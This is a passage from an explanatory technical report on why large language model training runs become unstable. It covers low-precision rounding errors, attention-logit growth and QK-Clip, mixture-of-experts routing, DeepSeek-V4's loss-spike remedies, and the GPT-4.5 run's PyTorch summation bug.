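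In the paper's example, a block contains the factors 0.897, 0.896, 0.884, 0.885 and 0.904. If 0.904 is the largest in the block, X is 2^(−1 − 8), or 1/512. Dividing by X gives numbers between 452 and 463, but the largest value in E4M3 is 448, so all five become 448. Multiplying by X then turns each of them into 0.875, which removes the differences between them and leaves every factor 1% to 3% too small. The same error recurs at every step while the factors stay in this range. If they had all been just above 1, X would have been 1/256 and the divided values would have been well below 448.

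Su and colleagues estimated how rounding errors affect the gradient by comparing the two runs' gradients at each step. The loss tended to diverge once the difference between the gradients was about twice the size of the FP32 gradient. This threshold is hard to interpret because the parameters of the two runs also drift apart, so the gradients would differ somewhat even if the rounding errors stopped.

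A much smaller error could matter for a model at the edge of stability. In their simplified theory, if the gradient error can reach a fraction ζ of the gradient, and ζ is less than 1, the highest curvature that training can tolerate falls from 2/η to

2 / ((1 + ζ)η)

With ζ at 0.25, the limit is 20% lower, so a run that was barely stable in FP32 could diverge with the same learning rate and data.

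### Changing precision before a failure

The researchers also tested whether changing the precision partway through training could stop a run from diverging. They took a small network that was stable in FP32 but diverged around step 5,090 in the 8-bit format E4M3, and changed the precision at either step 4,500 or step 5,080. At step 4,500, either switching entirely to FP32 or using the 8-bit format only in the forward pass prevented the divergence. Keeping either the activations in BF16 or the layer-normalization factors out of the 8-bit format delayed it considerably.

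At step 5,080, none of the changes prevented the divergence, not even switching to FP32. The parameters or the optimizer's running averages were probably already damaged by then. A developer who rolled back only ten steps and raised the precision might therefore see the run fail again. Increasing the shared exponent by one, which avoids the overflow in the example above, did not prevent the divergence at either step, so this overflow cannot have been the only cause.

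In language models, Su and colleagues tried two remedies from the start of training. One kept activations and layer normalization in BF16, and the other used the 8-bit format only in the forward pass. Both made training stable in every 8-bit configuration they tested. For four of the model sizes, the table shows how much the final loss on held-out text differed from that of a BF16 run. The smallest model trained on 141 tokens per parameter and the largest on 13.

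| Weights and activations | 0.16B | 0.23B | 0.31B | 0.54B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4M3 weights, BF16 activations | 0.000 | −0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| E5M2 weights, BF16 activations | +0.105 | +0.112 | +0.004 | −0.001 |
| E4M3 for both, forward pass only | +0.005 | +0.002 | +0.004 | −0.001 |
| E5M2 for both, forward pass only | +0.010 | +0.057 | +0.019 | +0.004 |

E4M3 weights with BF16 activations matched BF16 training at every size. E5M2 weights, which have one fewer fraction bit, also trained stably but could end with a loss more than 0.1 nats higher.

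### From a rounding error in attention to divergence

BF16 has also caused failures. For more than two years, developers reported that training small GPT-2 models in BF16 with FlashAttention could diverge after several thousand steps. Standard attention avoided the problem but was slower.

Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure in a 12-layer GPT-2, using the same batches in the same order each time. They replaced parts of the calculation until they found the one responsible. Training failed when only the second layer used FlashAttention, and did not fail when every layer except the second used it. The fault came from that layer's sum of the value vectors, which carry the information that attention passes between tokens. Training was stable when they computed just this sum in FP32.

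Before normalizing, FlashAttention weights each value vector by exp(logit − largest logit), so the token with the largest logit has a weight of exactly 1. When several tokens tie for the largest logit, their value vectors all enter the sum unscaled. In the entries that caused problems, most of the values were negative.

The sum of two such BF16 numbers can need one more bit than BF16 has. If that bit is 1, the sum is exactly halfway between two BF16 values. Ties should round up about as often as down, but the other tokens add small amounts that can push the sum just past the halfway point. In an example from the paper, the sum is −4.70399. The nearest BF16 values are −4.6875 and −4.71875, and their midpoint is −4.703125, so the sum rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. When the extra bit is 0, the error is positive but usually much smaller, so the output is too negative on average.

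The backward pass then reuses this output. For each token t, FlashAttention calculates a number δ_t by multiplying the output by its gradient, entry by entry, and adding up the results. In the affected entries, the gradient tended to be negative as well, so the errors in δ_t were mostly positive. They reach the gradient of the query weights through the formula

gradient error = α Σ_t (error in δ_t) · R_t

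where α is a constant and R_t is a matrix that depends on the token's input and the keys it attends to. If these matrices varied at random, their contributions would mostly cancel. Qiu and Yao found that they were similar across tokens and training steps, so the errors kept changing the query weights in the same direction. The weights grew, the activations grew with them, and the loss exploded.

Subtracting the same number from every logit does not change the softmax, so their repair subtracts more than the largest logit when there is a tie, which makes every weight less than 1. The same GPT-2 model then trained for 600,000 steps without diverging. This strongly supports their explanation, because the change would make no difference in exact arithmetic. They caution that the result may not carry over to other architectures, larger models or 8-bit formats.

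### A stable run with wrong gradients

*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that this repair did not solve. The researchers trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3, a newer version of the software. Training looked healthy for the first 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold, and the final loss was 0.2 nats higher than in a matching run with FP32 attention.

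The excess gradient came almost entirely from two of the 24 layers. Recomputing only those layers' attention gradients in FP32, on a saved copy of the model, reduced the gradient norm by a factor of more than 100. As in the GPT-2 case, part of the error came from the saved attention output, but a different rounding fault caused it. Correcting that fault prevented the blow-up, but in data from the affected layers, the typical error in the query gradients was still 219% of the correct gradient.

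The remaining error arises later in the backward pass. For any one token, the gradients of its attention logits should add up to zero, because raising all the logits equally has no effect. FlashAttention-3 rounds these gradients to BF16 before multiplying them by the keys, and the rounded values may no longer add up to zero. In an example from the paper, the gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. BF16 rounds the first to 1, which leaves a sum of −3/1024. If every key has an entry of 65,536 in the same position, the correct query gradient there is zero. With the usual scaling by 1/8, the calculated one is

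65,536 × (−3/1024) / 8 = −24

Real keys are far smaller than this, but the error grows when keys become large relative to the differences between them. Typical attention logits in the two layers reached about 39,000 and 49,000 in the run with only the saved output corrected, compared with about 7 in the FP32 run. Wortsman and colleagues showed that high learning rates can also make attention logits grow, but both runs used the same learning rate. Some of the logit growth that developers control with QK norm may therefore begin as a rounding error.

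Chen, Dong and colleagues corrected the gradients by subtracting the leftover sum, and the run ended at a loss of 1.665, the same as with FP32 attention. They also tried Qiu and Yao's released code, which had been harmless in GPT-2, but training stalled at a loss of about 2.3 in this model, which has larger logits. The code can subtract twice the largest logit. If logits tied at 25, their weights would then be exp(−25), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is below the minimum the code allows for their total. All these comparisons used one random seed and one model size.

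### Triggers and susceptibility in the output layer

In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen and colleagues distinguish what triggers a spike from what makes a model susceptible to one. They report that particular tokens triggered the fast spikes but identify no trigger for the slower time-bomb spikes. In time-bomb spikes, the model becomes susceptible as its output logits drift and BF16 rounds them more coarsely.

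Recomputing the output logits in FP32 and comparing them with the BF16 ones showed that this rounding error increased by orders of magnitude before each failure. The increase alone doesn't show that rounding caused the failures, since larger logits always have larger rounding errors. Better evidence comes from training 28-million-parameter models with different precision in the output layer. "BF16 mixed" keeps FP32 copies of that layer's weights, while "BF16 only" also stores the weights and the optimizer's averages in BF16. The table shows how many of five runs failed at each peak learning rate, with a dash for untested settings.

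| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| BF16 mixed | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| BF16 only | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Lower precision made the runs fail at lower learning rates. The difference between the two BF16 settings is harder to interpret, because storing weights in BF16 also loses small updates. Some of those failures may come from lost updates rather than from rounding the logits.

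Chen and colleagues also found that z-loss, μ-centering, and gradient descent with momentum in the output layer all kept the rounding error low. They suggest this is a shared reason these methods work. But all three also limit the size of the logits, so this finding does not separate the effect of rounding from other effects of large logits.

The learning rate of 0.1 was also far higher than in a normal large run, at about 700 times the K2-Horizon flagship's peak.

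### When the loss rounds to zero

Rounding can also disturb the loss calculation. Small classifiers trained long after they reach perfect accuracy sometimes have regular loss spikes, known as slingshots. Earlier researchers attributed these to the optimizer and the edge of stability. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, dispute this because the spikes disappeared when they computed only the loss in 64-bit precision and left the parameters in FP32.

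In their account, the instability starts when the correct answer's logit exceeds all the others by more than about 16. FP32 then rounds the correct answer's probability to exactly 1 and its gradient to zero. The wrong answers' gradients are tiny but not zero, so the gradients no longer add up to zero. The average output weights and the average internal vector then drift in opposite directions, each making the other grow faster.

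Eventually the lead shrinks for some examples, and the correct answer's gradient suddenly returns. By then Adam's average of squared gradients has become extremely small, so the update is about 50 times as large as the previous one. This last stage resembles the stale average that Bai and colleagues described. The optimizer is still part of the explanation, but a rounding error creates the conditions that make it overshoot.

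Language models seldom assign such high probability to the next token. Chen and colleagues report that when Liu and colleagues trained one with 110 million parameters, its logits grew abnormally but without slingshot spikes. Chen and colleagues then used another group's corrected loss calculation to test whether rounding in the loss contributed to their own time-bomb spikes. With a BF16 mixed output layer, all five runs had failed under the ordinary loss, but none failed under the corrected one. With BF16 only, all five still failed after the correction, though later. The logits kept growing in both settings. Rounding in the loss calculation thus seems to have contributed to the failures, but correcting it did not remove the drift that made the models susceptible.

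### What stability costs in speed

Developers accept the risk of rounding errors because low precision gives them more training per chip. Chen, Dong and colleagues found that a training step in their model took 33% longer with an efficient version of FP32 attention than with BF16 attention. Correcting the BF16 gradients added only 4.7%, about a seventh of the time that BF16 had saved. Moonshot AI also gives up some of the saving in its Kimi K3 model by keeping the attention output in FP32 during training.

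Other repairs add more to training time or memory use. One is to use 8-bit arithmetic only in the forward pass, which accounts for about a third of the arithmetic in training. If 8-bit arithmetic were twice as fast as 16-bit, this would save a sixth of the time spent on arithmetic, while using it throughout would save half. Su and colleagues emulated the formats in software, so their results do not show the actual speeds. Using FP32 for the output layer slows one of the largest multiplications in the model and doubles the memory needed for the output logits. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend restraining the logits and keeping the layer in BF16.

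These overheads are small compared with losing a long run, but a developer has to know which calculation to protect. A test that ended before 25 billion tokens would have missed the problem in the FlashAttention-3 run. The problem can go unnoticed even in a full run. When Chen, Dong and colleagues corrected only the saved output, the gradient norm stayed low to the end, but the loss settled 0.01 to 0.02 nats above that of the FP32 run. They could see this gap only because they had also trained the same model with more precise attention.

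## Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4: stabilising trillion-parameter models

Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers, have each trained a model with more than a trillion parameters and described how they kept the run stable. Moonshot noticed in a smaller trial that attention logits were growing out of control, limited them in its main run, and reported no loss spikes. DeepSeek's design already kept attention logits small, but the loss still spiked repeatedly. DeepSeek found two effective remedies but could not fully explain why they worked.

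### How Muon updates a weight matrix

Moonshot's Kimi K2, which is unrelated to K2-Horizon, is an MoE with 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens (Bai, Bao and colleagues, *Kimi K2*, 2025), which took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND estimate. The company used a modified version of Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole, whereas Adam rescales every parameter separately. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon substantially outperformed AdamW at the same model size and compute.

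Muon keeps a running total of past gradients, M. It splits M into U S Vᵀ, as MSign does with weight matrices, and discards the singular values in S:

M_t = μ M_{t−1} + G_t = U S Vᵀ

W_t = W_{t−1} − η (0.2 √max(n, m) · U Vᵀ + λ W_{t−1})

G is the gradient of an n × m weight matrix W, μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Suppose M has a singular value of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Gradient descent would move the weights 100 times as far in the first direction, but Muon moves them equally far in both. The factor 0.2 √max(n, m) makes a typical entry move by about 0.2 times the learning rate, which is about as far as Adam would move it.

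Splitting every large matrix exactly at each step would be slow, so Muon approximates U Vᵀ with repeated matrix multiplications, each of which turns a singular value s into

as + bs³ + cs⁵

The version in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does this ten times. In the first eight rounds, a is 3.4445, so very small singular values more than triple each time, and all the singular values end up fairly close to 1. The last two rounds use a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, which bring the values much closer to 1. For example, 0.7 becomes 0.97 and then 1.00.

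### Attention logits above 1,000

Before the main run, Moonshot trained an MoE with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, using unmodified Muon. The largest attention logit quickly passed 1,000. *Kimi K2* says that logits this large usually lead to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence, but it does not say that this trial failed. Wortsman and colleagues had earlier forced up the largest logit in a small model and found that the model got worse at about the same value.

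Moonshot's developers saw exploding logits more often with Muon than with AdamW, and they offer a hypothesis for why. A few large singular values usually dominate an Adam update. A Muon update pushes equally in every direction, so it may be more likely to line up with a direction in which the weights already stretch their input strongly, and each such update increases the stretch a little. Because the logits depend on the product of the query and key weights, growth in the two multiplies.

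They support the first part of this hypothesis with measurements from an earlier 16-billion-parameter model, whose weights spread their stretching more evenly across directions under Muon than under Adam. They did not measure whether the updates line up with the weights, as the hypothesis requires. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, stretching became concentrated in a few directions before training collapsed, but weights that spread their stretching more evenly can apparently also produce runaway logits.

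Moonshot could not use QK norm, the standard remedy, because Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed vector for each token instead of its full keys and values. The model never computes the full keys when generating text, so it cannot normalize them. Soft-capping the attention logits was possible, but Moonshot considered it insufficient because query-key products can still grow without limit before the cap applies.

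### QK-Clip, step by step

Their solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the logits. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which have their own queries and keys and work in parallel. After every optimizer step, the system does the following for each head:

1. It looks up S, the head's largest attention logit anywhere in the batch, which it recorded while making the predictions.
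2. If S is no more than a threshold τ, it leaves the head alone. Moonshot set τ to 100.
3. Otherwise it calculates γ = τ / S and multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √γ.

Take a head whose largest logit is 144. Then γ is 100/144, or 0.694, and √γ is 0.833. The queries and keys each shrink to 83.3% of their length, so every logit in the head shrinks to 69.4% of its size. The largest goes from 144 to 100, and a logit of 72 becomes 50. (The optimizer has also just changed the weights, so the next measurement would be close to 100 but not exactly that.)

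Latent attention needs a small adjustment, because each logit is the sum of a content part and a position part, and all heads share the key for the position part. Shrinking the shared key would also affect heads that are working normally, so the system leaves it unchanged and multiplies the head's own position query by the full γ. If the logit of 144 consisted of 120 for content and 24 for position, these would become 83.3 and 16.7, which add up to 100.

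QK-Clip also changes how the head distributes its attention. If two tokens' logits differ by 14.4, clipping reduces the difference to 10, and the higher-scoring token still gets more than 99.99% of the weight that the two share. A difference of 1.44 would shrink to 1, which would lower that token's share from 81% to 73%. Moonshot therefore had to check whether clipping made the model worse.

### A run without a loss spike

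To test whether QK-Clip harms training, Moonshot trained two MoE models with 3 billion parameters (0.5 billion active), one with QK-Clip and one without. It set the threshold to 30 instead of 100 so that clipping would interfere more. The loss curves were almost the same, and the clipped model's scores on later tests showed no statistically significant decline.

In the main run, the largest logit rose rapidly to 100 and stayed there while QK-Clip capped it. During the first 70,000 steps, about 500 of the model's 3,904 heads (12.7%) exceeded this threshold at least once. By step 70,000, roughly 30% of the way through training, every head had dropped below 100 on its own, and QK-Clip had no further effect. *Kimi K2* shows the unsmoothed loss at every step except the very beginning, and reports no spikes over the 15.5 trillion tokens.

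Zero spikes is a remarkable result for a run that used about 40% more compute than the K2-Horizon flagship. Moonshot did not train Kimi K2 without QK-Clip, however, so the result does not show how many spikes QK-Clip prevented. The comparison between the two small models tested whether clipping does harm, and the 53-billion-parameter trial showed that the logits explode without it. Moonshot describes no pair of runs in which the one without QK-Clip failed and the one with it did not. It also gives no numerical definition of a spike, so its count is hard to compare with the K2-Horizon developers' counts.

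Still, the evidence links the remedy closely to the problem. Moonshot's developers could measure the growing logits, knew from earlier research that large values were harmful, and intervened at a tenth of the level seen in the trial. They did not need to know why Muon makes the logits grow. They could also check at every step whether the limit was holding, long before any damage would have appeared in the loss.

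### Why routing adds ways to fail

Routing is another source of instability in an MoE, besides attention logits. The router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones, usually between six and eight in these models. Each expert is either selected or not, so a tiny update can change which sub-network processes the token. For example, if the last expert selected scores 0.301 and the next scores 0.300, the update can reverse their order. In a dense model, an equally small update would normally change the output only slightly.

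Uneven use of the experts is another problem. An expert that receives few tokens learns little, so the router is less likely to select it, and it can fall out of use. The busiest experts also slow the whole run, because the chips have to wait for each other at every layer. If an expert has a chip to itself and receives twice the average number of tokens, the other chips may be idle for half of that layer's running time.

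Developers counter this with balancing methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer StepFun on an MoE with 196 billion parameters, uses a penalty that spreads the work across groups of experts on different chips:

penalty = G Σ_g f_g p_g

G is the number of groups, f_g is the share of expert assignments that go to group g, and p_g is the total probability the router gives that group on average. With eight groups, the penalty is 1 when they share the work equally, about 2.3 when one group gets half and the others share the rest equally, and 8 when one group gets everything.

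*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports that the Muon optimizer, which was used to train Kimi K2, Step 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4, can make it harder to balance load across experts. In the first three MoE layers of its V4 models, DeepSeek replaces the learned router with a fixed function that chooses experts based on the token's identity, so the choice cannot drift during training. *DeepSeek-V4* does not say whether stability was the reason.

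Finally, a few experts can produce outliers, internal values far larger than usual. StepFun's developers report having to deal with these while training Step 3.5 Flash, along with collapsing experts and Muon's sensitivity to rounding. The model has 12,096 routed experts across its layers, so a fault in one would hardly change an average over the whole model. The developers built a monitoring system that continuously recorded measurements for small parts of each batch. They report only one loss spike in 17.2 trillion tokens, and the loss recovered from it.

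### Routing that lets later tokens affect earlier ones

Expert-choice routing guarantees a balanced load by assigning each expert a fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for it. The drawback is that whether an expert processes a token can depend on later tokens in the text.

Suppose an expert takes the two highest-scoring tokens from a passage of three, which score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. It takes the first and the third. At the second position, the model is supposed to predict the third token without seeing it. But the expert skipped the second token only because the third scored higher, so the skip gives the model a clue about the third token. When the trained model generates text, the third token does not exist yet, so the expert would process the second token and the model would lose the clue it learned to use.

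Token dropping can cause the same problem. Here tokens choose their experts, but an expert that exceeds its capacity drops the lowest-scoring tokens, so a high-scoring token late in the passage can displace an earlier one. Dropping the latest tokens first would avoid this within a passage, but would treat long passages unevenly. DeepSeek's main balancing method avoids the problem by adding a small bias to each expert's score and adjusting it gradually between steps. This makes overloaded experts less likely to be chosen while still routing each token independently.

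According to one rumour, Meta's Llama 4 was underwhelming because its routing broke the order of the text in this way. A similar rumour links token dropping to problems with Google's Gemini 2 Pro. Both claims are second-hand and have no published evidence. The mechanism is plausible, and it would be hard to notice during training because information leaked from later tokens would make the training loss misleadingly low. The shortfall would appear only when the model had to generate text one token at a time.

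### DeepSeek-V4's recurring spikes

DeepSeek trained two V4 models. The table compares them with Kimi K2 and Step 3.5 Flash, with compute calculated from 6ND.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss spikes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | None |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 196 billion | 11 billion | 17.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | One |
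| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Recurring in one or both V4 models |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Recurring in one or both V4 models |

The developers had taken precautions against known problems. The new attention design let them normalize the queries and compressed keys just before attention, so they did not need QK-Clip. For the few parts of the model that still used AdamW, they set ε to 10⁻²⁰, even lower than the value that had helped Wortsman and colleagues.

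DeepSeek's developers also redesigned the connections between layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a single vector for each token. The V4 models use hyper-connections, which carry four such vectors and mix them at every layer. In earlier tests, training often became unstable when many of these layers were stacked. Any stretching of the vectors multiplies from layer to layer, as in Ren and colleagues' analysis, so the developers restricted the mixing matrices to non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Multiplying by such a matrix, or by many in a row, cannot make the input longer. This restriction has a clear mathematical justification, unlike the remedies the developers found later.

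Even with these safeguards, the loss spiked. Rollbacks restored the run temporarily but did not stop the spikes from recurring. DeepSeek's developers found that the spikes consistently came with outliers in the MoE layers, and that routing seemed to make the outliers worse. They do not say how many spikes occurred or which of the two models had them.

DeepSeek reported no rollbacks during the 2024 training of its earlier large model, DeepSeek-V3. V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3, but DeepSeek also changed the optimizer, the attention and the connections between layers. Comparing the two runs therefore cannot establish whether size caused the difference.

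### Choosing experts with older parameters

The first remedy, Anticipatory Routing, delays the effect of each update on the choice of experts. With a delay of ten steps, for example, the system would fetch the text for step 1,000 at step 990, use the current router to choose each token's experts, and store those choices. At step 1,000, it would process the text with the latest parameters but send each token to the experts chosen at step 990.

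DeepSeek's developers describe the aim as breaking a vicious cycle between routing and outliers, but do not set out each stage. An outlier may cause a large update, which changes the tokens' internal vectors and therefore the router's choices at the next step. Some tokens might then reach experts that have not learned to process them, which would produce more outliers. If so, a delay would let the rest of the model adjust to an update before the routing changed. Nobody has tested this account on the V4 models.

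Choosing the experts in advance requires an extra prediction pass, which would add about a third to the computation in a training step. The developers limited the extra time to about 20% by overlapping this pass with other work. They used Anticipatory Routing only when the system detected a spike. The system then rolled back a short way, switched the technique on for a period, and returned to normal training. If it was on for 5% of the run, it would add about 1% to the total training time. The developers call the overall overhead negligible and report no loss of performance.

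The case for this remedy is somewhat stronger than that for skipping data in PaLM's run, because DeepSeek's developers had also tried rollbacks alone and seen the spikes return. A better test, which *DeepSeek-V4* does not report, would resume training several times from the same checkpoint, with and without the delay, and count the spikes.

### Limiting the values inside each expert

The second remedy acts on the outliers themselves. Each expert calculates two lists of numbers from its input, a gate g and a linear part u, and combines them entry by entry with a function called SwiGLU:

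output = g · σ(g) · u, with σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^−g)

When g is large, σ(g) is almost 1 and the output is close to g times u, so if both are 100, the output is about 10,000. DeepSeek's developers kept u between −10 and 10 and capped g at 10, which limits every output to about 100 in size. The gate g needs no lower limit, because gσ(g) is close to zero when g is very negative. They used this clamping throughout the training of both models and report that it effectively eliminated the outliers without reducing performance.

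Several papers support the idea that SwiGLU enlarges outliers. *PowLU* (2026) proposes replacing it with a function that grows more slowly for large inputs, and reports fewer outliers and loss spikes with competitive results. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) explains why the problem can worsen late in a run. During long training with weight decay, the weights behind g and u become more alike, so g and u tend to be large at the same time. Their product can then exceed the largest value a 4-bit number format can represent and make training diverge.

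However, SwiGLU does not seem to be the original source of the outliers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found very large activations with every feed-forward design it tested, and even in models with attention alone. SwiGLU made them much larger and produced them in a single step, while simpler designs built them up over several layers. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) found similar outliers in small models without a gate, and training became more stable when the size of the outliers was controlled. Clamping may therefore work by limiting the damage from outliers without removing their cause.

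Limiting large values can also make training worse. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that capping activations at 1,000 in the main vector that each layer adds to led to frequent loss spikes and a final loss 0.006 higher. It argues that models use outliers to rescale their other values. After normalization, a single huge entry makes all the others smaller. In a vector of 4,096 entries of size 1, adding 640 to one entry would shrink the rest to about a tenth. DeepSeek's clamp applies earlier, to the separate products inside an expert. An expert in V4-Pro then forms weighted sums of 3,072 such products, so it can still add a large value to the main vector.

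Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, limits g and u more gently, replacing them with 4 · tanh(g/4) and 25 · tanh(u/25) but leaving the g inside σ unchanged. The output again cannot exceed 100, but the gradient shrinks gradually near the limit, whereas a hard clamp sets it to zero. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compared two models with 393 million parameters, one with ordinary SwiGLU and one with this version. The version with limits scored slightly lower on five of six tests and slightly higher on the other, and no difference exceeded 1.5 percentage points. With only one run of each, these differences could be due to chance.

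### How far DeepSeek understood its remedies

*DeepSeek-V4* describes both remedies as effective but acknowledges that "their underlying principles remain insufficiently understood". It is also unclear why the run still needed Anticipatory Routing if the spikes always came with outliers and clamping removed the outliers from the start. The developers may have discovered the outliers in an earlier attempt without clamping, or some may have arisen in parts of the MoE layers that the clamp does not cover. Separate runs with each remedy would help settle this, but they would be extremely expensive at V4-Pro's size.

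DeepSeek's developers had at least located the problem in the MoE layers, and they chose remedies that acted there. But they had no equivalent of Moonshot's logit threshold, which could be used to detect instability before it affected the loss. Anticipatory Routing switches on only after a spike has begun. The developers say they will study the foundations of training stability and monitor more internal measurements to predict such problems in future models.

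## GPT-4.5: a test of scaling pretraining compute

Moonshot and DeepSeek published the sizes, token counts and designs of their models, but OpenAI disclosed none of these for GPT-4.5. When it released the model in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described it as its largest yet. That April, three of the people who built it discussed the training run in a recorded conversation with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Alex Paino had led the machine-learning side of pretraining, Amin Tootoonchian was the chief system architect, and Daniel Selsam worked on data efficiency and algorithms. They said the run was much slower than planned at first, and that it kept crashing because of a bug that hardly anyone on the team suspected.

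### Planning for ten times the compute of GPT-4

The project began about two years before the conversation, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the recording with direct quotations, the goal was a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Nobody has a scale for measuring that, and the number refers to compute. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes the team's convention that each whole version number stands for a hundredfold increase in compute, so half a version stands for a factor of √100, or ten.

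The team expected the additional compute to lower the model's loss on text it had never seen. From experience, they believed a lower loss would make the model better at many things, including some they could not predict. They preferred to test on OpenAI's internal code because they knew it was not in the training data. If test text has leaked into the training data, a model that only memorizes more will seem smarter.

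OpenAI has not said how many chips it used, but GPT-4's training run allows a rough estimate. According to leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis and cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-4 took about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs for 90 to 100 days. The article counts an H100, the next generation, as about three A100s, so ten times the compute would need roughly 80,000 H100s for the same period. Tootoonchian said that no single cluster available to OpenAI was large enough, so the team had to train across several. They also had to change how their software managed the model's state during the run.

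The team started work about a year before the run and carried out several very large trials, which they call de-risking runs. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of the conversation, describes the method. The engineers started from GPT-4's configuration, which they knew to be stable, and added new features one at a time, checking whether each feature's benefit persisted as the models grew. Suppose a feature lowers the loss by 0.03 nats in a small model, by 0.02 with ten times the compute and by 0.01 with a hundred times. A developer who had tested only the small model would adopt the feature, but if the trend continued, it would give no benefit at a thousand times the compute.

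The trials also tested whether the model's design suited the hardware, which the two sides of the team had worked on together for six to nine months before the launch. But even very large trials did not prepare the team for everything. The team said that one of the more surprising findings of the main run was how differently parts of their work scaled.

### Launching with problems unsolved

The team started the run with a list of known problems. They said they nearly always launch "with a lot of unresolved issues" and work through them while the model trains. They described balancing fixes made beforehand against an unreasonable delay to the launch. A new cluster loses value while it sits idle, and waiting would not have revealed the faults that appear only at full scale.

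Training was at first far slower than the team had predicted. At one point the estimated time to completion was two years, and it fell to "something tangible" only after the engineers had resolved several of the problems. Tootoonchian recalled that the whole team's mood changed when that happened. Some changes the team made to the training method during the run also helped more than expected.

Hardware failures caused some of the lost time. They are more frequent in larger clusters, but developers can plan for a known failure rate by saving checkpoints often enough. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* concludes that they will not limit the size of training runs in practice.

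Knowing the failure rate helps less with kinds of failure that nobody has seen before. Tootoonchian said that the variety of failures grew along with their number, and Hamamoto reports that OpenAI met some that the hardware vendors had not. One reason, according to Lockwood (2026) in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, is that developers have trained frontier models on some of the first chips off the production line, together with new processors, network cards and protocols. Rare faults that factory testing misses then appear during the training run, often with error messages that no automatic system can interpret.

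Failures were frequent early in the GPT-4.5 run and dropped significantly as the team came to understand the hardware. Keeping the run going took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Tootoonchian said the system was at the edge of what the team could keep up with, and that another tenfold increase would require fault tolerance designed together with the model.

The team spent much of the run watching loss curves and other measurements. They had built tools to distinguish between hardware faults, corrupted data, machine-learning bugs and race conditions, in which the result depends on which part of a program finishes first. Even so, they compared the job to reading tea leaves. About half the measurements that looked bad turned out to be harmless. One team member thought this was about right, because fewer false alarms would mean the team wasn't looking closely enough.

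### The bug in a summation function

The hardest problem the engineers described was in software. The run crashed once every hundred to once every thousand steps, and they also had several other open bugs with seemingly different symptoms. They kept investigating the crashes as a matter of discipline, because such crashes should not happen at all. Crashes at that rate are easy to dismiss because the system can reload a checkpoint and continue, as it would after a hardware fault.

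The team listed the possible causes and voted on the most likely one. According to Hamamoto, they first suspected OpenAI's own kernels, the small programs that tell a GPU how to carry out an operation. This was sensible because far fewer people had used those kernels than had used PyTorch, the standard open-source library for training neural networks. The actual cause was a bug in torch.sum, PyTorch's function for adding up a list of numbers, which had received the fewest votes.

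OpenAI mostly ran kernels written in Triton, a programming language for GPUs. For a few operations that had little effect on speed, it used ordinary PyTorch functions instead. One of these calls ran a part of torch.sum that most users never use. Hamamoto and *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), a set of machine-made notes on the recording, both report that the fault depended on the data and made the function access memory it should not have. This fault differs from the rounding bias discussed earlier, which makes a sum wrong even though every operation works as designed.

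An engineer found the bug by reading the code and noticing that OpenAI's run used this unlikely path. The team fixed the line, and all the outstanding bugs disappeared.

OpenAI has not explained how the fault produced each symptom, but a bad memory access can easily produce more than one. If the program isn't allowed to access the address, it crashes. If access is allowed but the address holds other data, the program may continue with a wrong number. A GPU works through a queue of operations and may report an error only after it has moved on to later ones, so the crash can seem to come from correct code. An engineer who sorted these problems by symptom would have looked for several bugs instead of one.

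Several problems stopped together after the fix, which is good evidence for the diagnosis because this would be unlikely if they were unrelated. If crashes had been the only symptom, it would have taken longer to confirm that the fix worked. For example, if crashes occurred at random, once every 1,000 steps on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no crashes in 3,000 steps even without a fix.

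The trials could also have missed the bug because it was so rare. Suppose the cluster had 100,000 chips, each equally likely to trigger the bug, and crashed once every 1,000 steps. A single chip would then trigger it once in 100 million steps, and a trial on 1,000 chips would crash once every 100,000 steps. Engineers would probably blame that one crash on a faulty machine. On the large cluster, the bug caused crashes often enough to investigate, although each chip was no more likely to trigger it.

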